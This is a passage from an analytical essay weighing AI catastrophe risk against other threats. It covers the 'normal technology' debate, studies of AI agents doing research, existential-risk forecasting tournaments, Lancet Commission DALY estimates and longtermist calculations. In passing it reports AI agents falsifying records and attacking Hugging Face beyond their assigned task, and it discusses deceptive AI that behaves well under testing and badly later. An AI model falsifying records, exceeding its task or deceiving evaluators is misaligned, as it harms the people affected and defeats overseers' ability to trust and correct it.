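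This is fairly good evidence that AI won't replace most workers suddenly. It is much weaker evidence about harm, because a criminal with a capable model doesn't have to reorganise a company or satisfy a regulator first. Kapoor and Narayanan concede this in their reply to Thompson and base their case on defence instead. A slow start may also be a poor guide to what follows. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique of their essay, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this puts AI in the same class as earlier technologies.

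### Learning from failure

Resilience depends on society surviving a failure and learning from it, which Grey and Segerie say is impossible with existential risks. Yudkowsky and Soares warn on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that officials may misunderstand the problem so badly that they treat AI as a normal technology and worry about overregulating it.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that no organisation would hand important decisions to an untested system. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it tried to steal them, its owners would switch it off and redesign it while the stakes were still low, long before anyone let it run a factory.

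That works for a system that simply makes mistakes, but a deceptive one could behave well in tests and badly later. The paper calls deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. It notes that researchers can examine the inside of a model and use other AI systems to catch it lying, and that securing banks and power grids would limit what it could do. The incidents of 2026 partly support this, since investigators found the records that OpenAI's agents had falsified. But they found them after the attack, and more capable agents would presumably leave fewer traces.

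Narayanan also rejects the future this fear assumes. He says that if AI systems came to own companies and hire and fire people, it would be a catastrophe for human dignity and democracy, even if the systems behaved perfectly. He wants governments to prevent this. But a firm that keeps people in charge may lose business to one that doesn't, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, so governments would have to enforce such a rule despite strong commercial pressure.

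### AI that speeds up its own development

The framework could fail if AI research enters a loop of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems, leading to an intelligence explosion. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor said they had barely discussed this possibility because better technical design can't remove the obstacles outside the laboratory. They acknowledged in a footnote that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if it happened. By July 2026, Narayanan was taking it more seriously. He said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, which self-improvement might cause.

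The best evidence that AI has not yet automated AI research comes from Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They asked the researchers behind two unpublished papers for their main questions, then gave each question to an AI agent with six days and a budget of several thousand dollars. Those researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, reviewed the results and rejected both.

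According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a summary of the study from August, the agents had some promising ideas but dropped them after testing them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day. When AI reviewers pointed out problems, the agents added caveats instead of trying something new. They also managed their resources badly. R&D World reports that they spent $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000 budgets, while a further run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol spent its whole budget in just over two days, with about 100 hours left.

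Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. Narayanan and Kapoor, who helped run the study, are known for doubting that explosive progress is near. They acknowledge this and recruited colleagues with other views, some of whom disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or got stuck on their first ideas.

Other tests from early 2026 found similar weaknesses, though all these results will soon be out of date. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026), agents tried to produce four research papers from start to finish, and three attempts failed. The fourth paper was accepted at an experimental conference that required AI systems as lead authors. In *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent beat the solution from one of the better papers at a leading 2025 conference, but only in a single run.

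Even good AI researchers might not produce runaway progress if some of the work stays slow. Computer scientists describe this with Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the work that AI can speed up, and *s* is how many times faster it makes that share. If AI does half of the work a hundred times faster, research goes only about twice as fast, because the other half still takes people as long as before. Kapoor and Narayanan use the law to argue that bottlenecks could keep progress slow, but it can also support the opposite conclusion. If AI does 90% of the work a hundred times faster, research goes about nine times as fast, and at 99% it goes about fifty times as fast. The argument therefore depends on how much of AI research AI can't speed up, which nobody has measured.

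Narayanan thinks a good deal of it will. AI does best at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as making a model run faster, but nobody knows how to check automatically whether a research idea is original. He adds that even a brilliant AI scientist would have to wait for real-world tests, which can take 10 to 15 years for a new medical treatment. That is a good reason to doubt that self-improving AI would quickly cure cancer, but it is less reassuring about cyberattacks, which don't depend on slow trials.

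The research so far suggests that AI wasn't ready to run its own development in mid-2026, but it doesn't rule out Daniel Kokotajlo's guess that there's a 50% chance companies will automate all of AI research by the end of 2028.

### The regulation this view requires

Narayanan and Kapoor want a good deal of AI regulation, though they are often read as opposing it. Factories, mines and steamboats became dangerous when owners could save money by putting other people at risk, and regulation stopped this by making the owners pay for the harm. They want governments to do the same with AI, through inspections, liability for harm and rules suited to each industry. They also want stronger safety nets for people who lose their jobs, and suggest taxing AI companies to support journalism and the arts. A review of their work in the legal journal Jotwell notes that their argument doesn't apply to laws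 against AI's present harms, such as deepfakes.

This programme's greatest weakness is probably that it needs a competent government. Resilience takes new laws, steady funding and cooperation between many agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US federal government is bad at all of this, and that in May 2026 it had yet to take concrete action even on measures both sides of the debate support, such as transparency and audits. A president can restrict AI companies much more easily than Congress can repair the computer systems of thousands of hospitals.

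Treating AI like other technologies could also justify stricter rules than the authors want. They would mostly regulate how people use AI and leave its development alone, apart from requiring some transparency. An older Lawfare article points out that aviation is regulated differently. The US aviation regulator has to approve a new aircraft before it flies, and further rules cover pilots, maintenance and passengers.

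Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that an AI model is more like a computer than an aircraft, because it has no single purpose and nobody can build a computer that criminals can't use. That is a strong reason not to expect an inspector to certify that a model can't be misused. But an inspector could still check before release whether a model stays within its assigned task, which the agents that attacked Hugging Face failed to do.

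## How likely an AI catastrophe is

All four positions depend partly on how likely an AI catastrophe is. Nobody can measure that, so researchers ask people to estimate it. Toby Ord's one-in-thirty figure for pandemics comes from a widely quoted set of estimates he published in 2020. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from any cause within a hundred years at about one in six. AI accounted for most of that, at one in ten, while he put the risk from nuclear war at one in a thousand. These were one philosopher's judgments, and like any estimates of existential risk, they included outcomes other than extinction.

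### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to improve predictions, put similar questions to a much larger group. It ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Superforecasters have a proven record of accurate forecasts but usually aren't specialists in the subjects they forecast. The experts included specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and existential risk generally. Participants made forecasts alone, then joined teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to change one another's minds.

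It is hard to reward forecasters for accuracy when the outcome won't be known until 2100, so the institute used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards them for predicting what other participants will say, on the theory that careful people will converge on the truth. Rose Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, reports that the best scorers gave lower estimates of AI risk. But superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so the method may also reward people for knowing their colleagues.

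The tournament defined a catastrophe as a threat that kills, within five years, more than 10% of the people alive, and extinction as one that kills everyone or leaves fewer than 5,000 people. The table shows each group's median estimate of the chance by 2100. The AI figures are from Hadshar, the nuclear figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*, the pathogen figures from Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, and the totals from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

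| Threat | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. Dividing their median probability of extinction by their median probability of catastrophe gives a rough estimate that one AI catastrophe in six would end in extinction, compared with one nuclear catastrophe in fifty. *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on the results, points out that people in bunkers and on remote islands would survive a nuclear war, whereas an AI system could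 deliberately hunt down survivors.

The experts ranked AI first at both thresholds, but their ranking is less reliable than the superforecasters' because a different group of experts rated each threat, while the superforecasters rated them all. About 30 AI experts estimated the risk from AI, 13 nuclear experts estimated the risk from nuclear weapons, and only seven specialists in biological risk answered the final pathogen questions. People who choose to study a danger may be inclined to rate it highly.

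Whether AI or nuclear weapons ranks as the greater risk depends on the deadline as well as the threshold. In 2022, both superforecasters and experts thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe by 2030, meaning the deaths of hundreds of millions of people. Superforecasters put the chances at 0.5% for nuclear weapons and 0.01% for AI, while the experts put them at 1% and 0.35%. For a catastrophe by 2050, the experts put AI ahead, at 5% to 3.4%. The tournament didn't ask for the chance of a climate catastrophe, so its forecasts can't be used to rank AI against climate change.

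The institute also asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 and the time of 100 new researchers among the threats, and both groups gave AI the largest share. When it asked them to divide $50 billion in a world that had spent nothing on any of these threats, superforecasters ended up putting nuclear risk first. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded, even though they thought it deserved less than nuclear risk in total. By the test of neglectedness, someone can put the next dollar into AI without believing that AI is the most likely catastrophe.

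### Newer estimates

Concern is also common among AI researchers in general. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. According to DailyAI, the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. Between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least 10%. The outcome in the survey is broader than the tournament's definition of extinction, so the 5% doesn't contradict the AI experts' 3%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists a further round in 2024, with results to follow.

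The institute's own newest estimates are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Its panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public answered between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The threshold was again the death of more than 10% of the world's people within five years, but this time the forecasters gave separate estimates for slow and rapid progress in AI. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. These are the median experts' estimates:

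| AI progress by 2030 | AI catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

To get a single estimate from these figures, one also has to say how likely rapid progress is. If *q* is that probability, and if slow and rapid progress are treated as the only possibilities, then

chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 = 2% × (1 − *q*) + 10% × *q*

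On the median expert's figures, someone who gives rapid AI progress a one in four chance would put the risk of catastrophe at 4%. Someone certain of rapid progress would put it at 10%, and someone certain it won't happen would put it at 2%. Disagreement about the speed of AI therefore changes the estimate by at most eight percentage points, though that is still a large difference when hundreds of millions of lives would be lost.

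The panel also estimated the chance of a catastrophe from any cause. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow. At 30%, AI could still be the largest single threat, because the other 70% covers all other causes, but it would no longer outweigh them combined.

The institute recruited a different panel and tied the new estimates to scenarios, so the drop from the 12% that the median AI expert gave in 2022 doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

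Superforecasters take the risk of harm from AI seriously, though they have doubted that the harm would be enormous. When the panel estimated the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, the median superforecaster gave 70%, the median expert 62% and the public 35%. People who fear AI-driven cyberattacks or power grid failures will find plenty of support among both superforecasters and experts.

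*These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (Axios, July 2026) reports a more alarming figure, from a survey in which researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 risks. It gives a one-in-five chance, within five years, of AI "gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing mass harm that could kill millions". That includes cases where an AI system gains a dangerous capability but nobody dies. One in five would be hard to believe as the chance that millions of people will die by 2031. The institute's experts gave a 62% chance of a much smaller disaster by 2050, and even odds that, if it happens by then, it will come by 2035, which implies only about a 31% chance of even the smaller disaster by 2035.

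### Why forecasters disagree

Sceptics may give lower estimates because they expect advanced AI to arrive later. After the tournament, the institute tested this by asking participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms society as profoundly. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. The two questions were worded slightly differently, but most of the disagreement seems to be about what happens after such systems exist.

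In the teams' written reasons, sceptics stressed that killing everyone would be hard, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI system would gain little by hunting them down. Worried participants replied that there were many possible methods, from biological weapons to attacks on supply chains, and that only one had to succeed.

The Forecasting Research Institute studied this disagreement more closely in April and May 2023 by having 22 people with opposing views examine each other's arguments. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published in 2024, reports that the median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics. The definition of catastrophe explains a little of this gap. When the institute asked instead about the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were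 32% and 1%. The worried group's estimate was therefore 32 times the sceptics', compared with about 167 times for existential catastrophe.

Neither group changed its views much. The journalist Dylan Matthews reasonably concluded that missing information wasn't the cause of the disagreement, because the participants had just received a great deal of it. According to Vox's *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024), the main disputes were over the long-term future of AI and who bears the burden of proof. Someone who thinks that predicting an unprecedented disaster requires strong evidence will start with a tiny probability, while someone who thinks it is reckless to build machines more capable than people without strong evidence that they are safe will start with a large one. Both can then read the same research without changing their estimates much.

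In the 2022 tournament, the most and least worried participants gave surprisingly similar forecasts on 45 shorter-term indicators. Because the two sides mostly expect the same things to happen soon, the next few years are unlikely to show which of them is right about 2100.

How governments respond to a serious but limited AI disaster might give an early indication of which side is right. Some forecasters on the institute's 2026 panel doubted that an AI catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity, partly because they expected warning events to bring in protective rules first. Their low estimates would become much harder to defend if a disaster killed thousands of people and no effective rules followed. If such rules did follow, the worried side would have to explain why they weren't enough.

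Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer another explanation for the 2022 results. They think participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more when their forecasts couldn't be proved wrong for a long time. The most worried participants made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried others were. This is fair evidence that the worried participants were biased, but the sceptics didn't change their views either, and the evidence doesn't show that they were right.

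The choice of participants matters too. About 42% of the experts said they had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has a strong interest in existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons, which suggests that part of the disagreement is about how fragile the world is rather than about AI.

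### How the forecasts turned out

Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares forecasts with outcomes on 38 of the 172 questions. Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome on four tests.

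| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts were less wrong about AI, but this is a weak reason to give their fears more weight, because the two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts were further off on the two examples the institute gives, the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity and the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, although the median of all their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's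 forecast.

The institute then found almost no correlation between people's short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. Being right about 2024 is therefore little help in deciding whose estimate for 2100 to trust. The questions that come due in 2030 will provide a harder test. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists by then, and the experts gave 9%.

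Superforecasters' errors about AI still give them a reason to raise their estimates. If advanced AI arrives sooner than they expected, it will have more time to cause a disaster than they allowed for. Their median estimate of extinction risk more than quadrupled when they assumed AGI by 2070, which suggests how large the increase should be. Their estimate would still be well below that of the AI experts, and test scores cannot show what a more capable system would do to people.

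### Using the numbers in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments shouldn't use such estimates at all. Insurers can estimate risk from records of many similar drivers, and astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts. Narayanan and Kapoor say that people forecasting extinction from AI are guessing, because they have no such record and no accepted theory. The blogger titotal adds in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that counting the deaths AI has caused so far wouldn't help, because it would probably give a tiny risk that applies only to today's technology.

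The estimates look like guesses. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more. The wording of the question can change estimates even more. When the institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds, such as one in a million, gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. Professional forecasters are probably less swayed by wording, but the tournament didn't test that.

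Even estimates of nuclear risk, which draw on decades of history, are sometimes inconsistent. Superforecasters in a study published by the Open Nuclear Network gave a 1% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 1.83% chance that they would kill more than a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, by 2050. Over the same period, 800 million deaths can't be more likely than at least 10 million, and the five extra years are unlikely to explain the difference.

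Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good track record can't tell us whom to believe about rare disasters. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they predict, except that one of them never goes below 1%. That forecaster will exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousand times over. But suppose the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and call the lowest figure that forecaster will give ε. Only a fraction ε of events fall below it, and under one common scoring rule the average penalty on those events is also about ε. Over all events, the difference in average score is therefore about ε². Chance variation in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of forecasts, *N*, so the difference shows up only when

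1/√*N* < ε², or *N* > 1/ε⁴

If ε is 1%, that takes about 100 million forecasts. The argument is sound, but it shows only that a track record can't reveal this kind of exaggeration, not that forecasters of AI risk exaggerate.

Narayanan and Kapoor give two reasons why forecasters might overestimate the risk. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and scoring rules severely penalize forecasters for calling something impossible if it then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly leave aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof lies with anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom. That is a defensible political principle, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low.

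The essay concludes that governments should choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and should reject restrictions on AI development. A reader objected that if nobody knows the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that good policies should also work if the risk turns out to be high. This is the best reply to the essay, because a government that does nothing is also relying on an estimate of the risk.

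A researcher quoted in Gary Marcus's newsletter suggests starting with the decision and asking how high the probability would have to be to change it. A policy saves more lives than it costs if

*p* > *C* ÷ (*r* × *L*)

Here *p* is the chance of a catastrophe without the policy, *C* is the number of deaths the policy causes, *r* is the share of the risk it removes, and *L* is the number of people the catastrophe would kill. Suppose, to take invented figures, that a safety rule delays new medicines and so causes 100,000 deaths, but removes a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that would kill 800 million people. The rule is worth having if *p* is above 0.125%. The superforecasters' 2.13% and the AI experts' 12% are both well above that, so a government wouldn't need to decide which group to believe. If the rule caused 4 million deaths, the threshold would be 5%, and the rule would be worth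 having by the AI experts' estimate but not by the superforecasters'.

A government that rejects the cheaper rule because the risk is speculative is therefore acting as if the risk were below 0.125%, unless it doubts that the rule would work. It may be right, but it has implicitly assumed a probability. The weak point of the calculation is *r*, because nobody has measured how much of the risk any rule would remove.

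Stating the number also makes forecasters easier to hold to account, according to *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus. That works well for forecasts of AI progress, which Narayanan and Kapoor also think governments can use, but nobody could check a forecast of extinction that came true. A number can also give a false sense of agreement. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of disaster at only 15%, which is higher than the median of either group in the tournament.

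Policymakers should be most careful with low estimates. The tournament asked for the chance of each outcome, taking everything into account, so participants had to guess which policies governments would adopt, a limitation Williams acknowledges. If superforecasters gave an AI catastrophe a 2.13% chance partly because they expected governments to control AI, the figure would become too low once a government used it to justify doing nothing.

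## How the harms compare on one scale

To compare an AI catastrophe with malaria, researchers have to multiply the catastrophe's probability by the harm it would do, and state both harms in the same unit. The most ambitious attempt comes from the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, a group of 35 specialists in health, economics, security and technology. The medical journal The Lancet announced the project in 2022, and the Commission launched its report in Berlin on 11 October 2026. Christopher Murray, one of its chairs, directs the institute that runs the Global Burden of Disease study, which estimated that the world lost 2.80 billion DALYs in 2023.

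The Commission estimates that malicious use of AI puts about 10.4 billion DALYs at stake between 2025 and 2100, more than five times its figure for climate change and less than half its figure for obesity. It calculated the three figures so differently that their order means much less than it seems to.

### Seventeen threats

The Commission reviewed hundreds of possible threats and kept those that passed three tests, according to the Greek health site Healthstat:

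- The threat could cost at least 1 billion DALYs by 2100.
- Researchers have enough data to model it.
- Policy could make a real difference to it.

A billion DALYs is about twice the toll of the COVID-19 pandemic. Fifteen of the 17 threats that passed are familiar: air pollution, antimicrobial resistance, childhood malnutrition, climate change, a collapse in international health aid, conventional war, heavy drinking, high blood pressure, income inequality, low educational attainment, natural pandemics, obesity, poor mental health, smoking and unhealthy ageing. The other two are malicious AI and nuclear war followed by famine. *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) reports that the Commission says only those two have "extinction potential" before 2100.

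Infobae's *La humanidad todavía tiene capacidad de actuar* (2026) reports that the Commission left coronary heart disease and several cancers off its list, despite the great harm they do, because they already receive substantial attention and money. The list therefore covers large problems that the Commission thinks governments neglect. The Commission also excluded asteroids and supervolcanoes as too unlikely this century.

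AI passes the second test only with the help of experts and superforecasters. The Commission relied on them because it had no past cases to model. CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* quotes the Commission as saying that no "malicious AI event of a truly global magnitude" has happened.

For each threat it then described a plausible better future and a plausible worse one. It reports the gap between them, which the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* calls "expected amenable" DALYs. "Amenable" means policy could in principle prevent the loss. The last column below divides each gap by the 2.80 billion DALYs the world lost in 2023.

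| Threat | DALYs at stake, 2025–2100 | Equivalent in years of the 2023 burden |
|---|---|---|
| Obesity, with poor diet and inactivity | 23.1 billion | 8.3 |
| Low educational attainment | 16.1 billion | 5.8 |
| Income inequality | 13.8 billion | 4.9 |
| Malicious AI | 10.4 billion | 3.7 |
| Nuclear war | 9.35 billion | 3.3 |
| Climate change | 1.89 billion | 0.7 |
| Cuts to health aid | up to 1.5 billion | 0.5 |

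The Commission expects the world to lose 246 billion DALYs over the whole period, or about 3.3 billion a year. The gaps can't be added up and compared with that total, because one person's illness can count under several threats. For example, heart disease caused by obesity, smoking and poverty counts under all three.

### Why the table is not a ranking

The Commission doesn't rank the threats, and Infobae reports that it warns readers against using the figures to do so. An editorial in The Lancet describes the aim as prompting action. The warning is right, because the numbers for AI and climate change measure different things. But readers will rank the threats anyway, and the warning is easy to overlook because the World Health Summit introduced the measure as a way "to compare this wide array of threats".

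The climate figure compares warming of about 1.8°C with warming of 4.4°C, and it counts only direct effects that researchers can model, such as extreme heat and air pollution. It omits displacement, drought and effects on mental health, and Infobae adds that it doesn't fully cover lost harvests. It also stops at 2100, when the damage would still be growing. By contrast, forecasters who estimate the chance that AI kills everyone include every route they can imagine, whether or not anyone can model it. If the Commission had asked the same forecasters for the chance of a climate catastrophe, or had counted only the harm from AI that it could model, the gap between the two figures would be very different.

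AI and nuclear war also differ from the rest of the table because the Commission weights their harm by its probability. Obesity will take billions of healthy years whether or not policy changes, though policy affects how many. Malicious AI causes no loss on this scale in most possible futures and kills everyone in a few. The 10.4 billion figure is an average over all of these futures, so the actual loss will almost certainly be different.

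Press accounts disagree about obesity. CNN reports that the potential loss from malicious AI is "about the same" as the loss from obesity and natural pandemics. Dockrill, Infobae and Healthstat give 23.1 billion for obesity, and *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) gives 23 billion. The larger figure, about 23 billion, is very likely right. It covers a cluster of risks that includes poor diet and lack of exercise, so CNN may have meant excess weight alone.

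The phrase "malicious use of AI" is also misleading, because the Commission includes loss of control as well as misuse. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* quotes the Commission's report on the routes to disaster: "The final pathway is loss of control". The 10.4 billion therefore covers both risks, and the number for either one alone should be smaller.

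### Where the AI figure comes from

Anderson traces the Commission's probabilities to the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. The Commission reports that superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.4% and AI specialists put it at 3%, which are the tournament's medians after rounding. The Commission's estimate therefore restates the tournament's result in a new unit. It adds no independent evidence that the danger is real, and it has every weakness of forecasts made before ChatGPT came out.

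Anyone can check the order of magnitude. If *p* is the chance of extinction, *N* the number of people alive and *h* the healthy years that an average person has left, then

expected healthy years lost = *p* × *N* × *h*

If the roughly 8.2 billion people alive today have an average of 40 healthy years left, extinction would mean losing 328 billion healthy years. With the superforecasters' 0.4% chance of extinction, the expected loss is 1.3 billion years, which is less than six months of the world's present burden of disease and injury. With the specialists' 3%, the expected loss is 9.8 billion years, or three and a half times the yearly burden.

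Catastrophes that most people survive would add to both totals. The tournament's AI experts gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity, including their 3% for extinction. If AI killed exactly a tenth of the world's people in the other 9%, that would add about 3 billion years and bring the experts' total to 12.8 billion. The superforecasters' total, calculated the same way, would be 1.9 billion. These totals are rough, since subtracting one median from another isn't strictly valid, but the Commission's 10.4 billion is much closer to the experts' total than to the superforecasters'. A reader who trusts the superforecasters should probably put AI near climate change in the table instead of above nuclear war.

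The figure for nuclear war suggests how much the method matters. The Commission estimates that preventing a nuclear conflict would avoid an expected 133 million deaths and 9.35 billion DALYs, according to Healthstat. That is about 70 DALYs per death, far more than the 40 healthy years assumed above. Some of the difference must be illness and hunger among survivors. Some may arise because health researchers usually measure early deaths against the longest life expectancy any population could hope for. Counting 70 years per person instead of 40 would raise the expected loss from AI by three-quarters, even if beliefs about AI stayed the same.

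### What the calculation implies

The specialists' estimate implies an expected loss of 9.8 billion healthy years to AI over 75 years, or about 130 million a year. The superforecasters' estimate implies about 17 million a year. Infectious diseases, poor nutrition and the dangers of pregnancy, birth and early infancy caused the loss of 681 million healthy years in 2023, about five times the specialists' yearly figure and 40 times the superforecasters'. Even the specialists' higher estimate therefore supports putting older problems first, if we count only people now alive and compare total harm.

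A higher probability of extinction reverses this. AI matches the Commission's figure for obesity when that probability reaches 7%, since 7% of 328 billion is 23 billion. Anderson reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. At 10%, the expected loss is 33 billion healthy years, or 3.3 billion a year for ten years, which is more than the world now loses each year to all diseases and injuries. Hubinger and the median superforecaster could agree on every fact about malaria and still rank it differently against AI, because their estimates of extinction risk differ.

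The expected figure also leaves out how the harm is distributed. A 0.4% chance of losing 328 billion years and a certain loss of 1.3 billion have the same average, but a government may reasonably treat them differently because it can recover from the certain loss and learn from it. DALYs can't express many people's value judgment that the death of everyone would be worse than the sum of the individual deaths, because it would also end every language, family and unfinished project.

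### When future generations count

DALYs are also a poor measure of extinction because they count harm only to people who exist, so a world without people has no DALYs. The Commission's figure for education reflects the same limitation on a smaller scale. Dockrill reports that better schooling lowers the projected burden partly by slowing population growth, which leaves fewer people who can fall ill. That makes sense for planning hospitals, but taken literally it would count an end to all births as a public health success.

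Longtermists count the lives that extinction would prevent as a loss. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known calculation in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He supposed that Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and that at least a billion people could live on it at any time. If each lives for about a century, there could be at least 10 million billion future lives, or 10^16. Bostrom concluded that lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least a hundred times as much as saving a million lives:

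10^16 × 10^−8 = 10^8, or 100 million lives

On the scale used above, the future would hold 7 × 10^17 healthy years if each life had 70 of them. A 0.4% chance of losing that future is an expected loss of 2.8 × 10^15 healthy years, which equals a million years of the present global burden. If only people now alive count, the expected loss equals less than six months of that burden. Counting future lives makes every other problem in the Commission's table negligible by comparison, unless it also changes the chance that humanity survives.

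Toby Ord accepts that the scale of the future matters enormously, but in *The Precipice* he also gives other reasons for protecting it. He argues that people today belong to a long partnership between generations, and that they would betray earlier generations by letting everything those generations built come to an end. He adds that extinction would destroy whatever is valuable about the only intelligent life known to exist. These reasons don't depend on multiplying by 10^16, so an objection to Bostrom's arithmetic doesn't refute them.

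One way to reject the arithmetic is to deny that failing to create a person harms anybody. On this view, extinction is terrible for the people it kills but harms no one else. That seems to make it acceptable for the present generation to leave behind a ruined planet as long as everyone agrees to have no children. Many people find this conclusion hard to accept, but it is equally hard for many to accept that a possible person in the year 500 million has a claim on today's health budget.

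David Thorstad, whose doubts about power-seeking AI are separate from this argument, objects without denying that future people matter. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he asks how long humanity can expect to last if the risk is as high as longtermists believe. Suppose that each century of human life has the same value *v* and carries the same chance *r* of extinction. A century counts only if humanity survives it, so the expected value of the future is

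*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If *r* is one in six in every century, as Ord estimates it is in this one, the formula gives 5*v*. Humanity could then expect five more centuries, whereas Bostrom assumed 10 million.

Now suppose that a policy removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leaves later centuries as they were. It raises the chance of surviving this century by *f* × *r*. Surviving the century is worth *v*/*r*, because that covers the century itself and everything that can be expected to follow. So

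value of the policy = (*f* × *r*) × (*v*/*r*) = *f* × *v*

The risk cancels out, so even a policy that abolished all of this century's risk (*f* = 1) would be worth only one century of human life, which is a great deal but far from astronomical. This is surprising because people usually treat a high risk as a reason to care more about reducing it. In Thorstad's model, a high risk also means that humanity will probably die out soon after this century even if it survives this one, so there is less future to save.

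Thorstad's argument defeats the claim that reducing existential risk matters almost infinitely more than anything else, but future people still count for a lot in the model. A century with 8.2 billion people contains 820 billion years of life. If the total risk of extinction is one in six per century, removing a 0.4-percentage-point risk is worth 0.004 × 6 × 820 billion, or about 20 billion years. That is fifteen times the 1.3 billion years for people now alive, and it would bring even the superforecasters' estimate close to the top of the Commission's table.

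Longtermists usually answer that the risk won't stay constant. They think humanity is passing through a "time of perils", after which the danger will fall to a low level and stay there. If the chance of extinction falls to *r*′ per century once this century is over, the value of the policy becomes

*f* × *r* × *v*/*r*′

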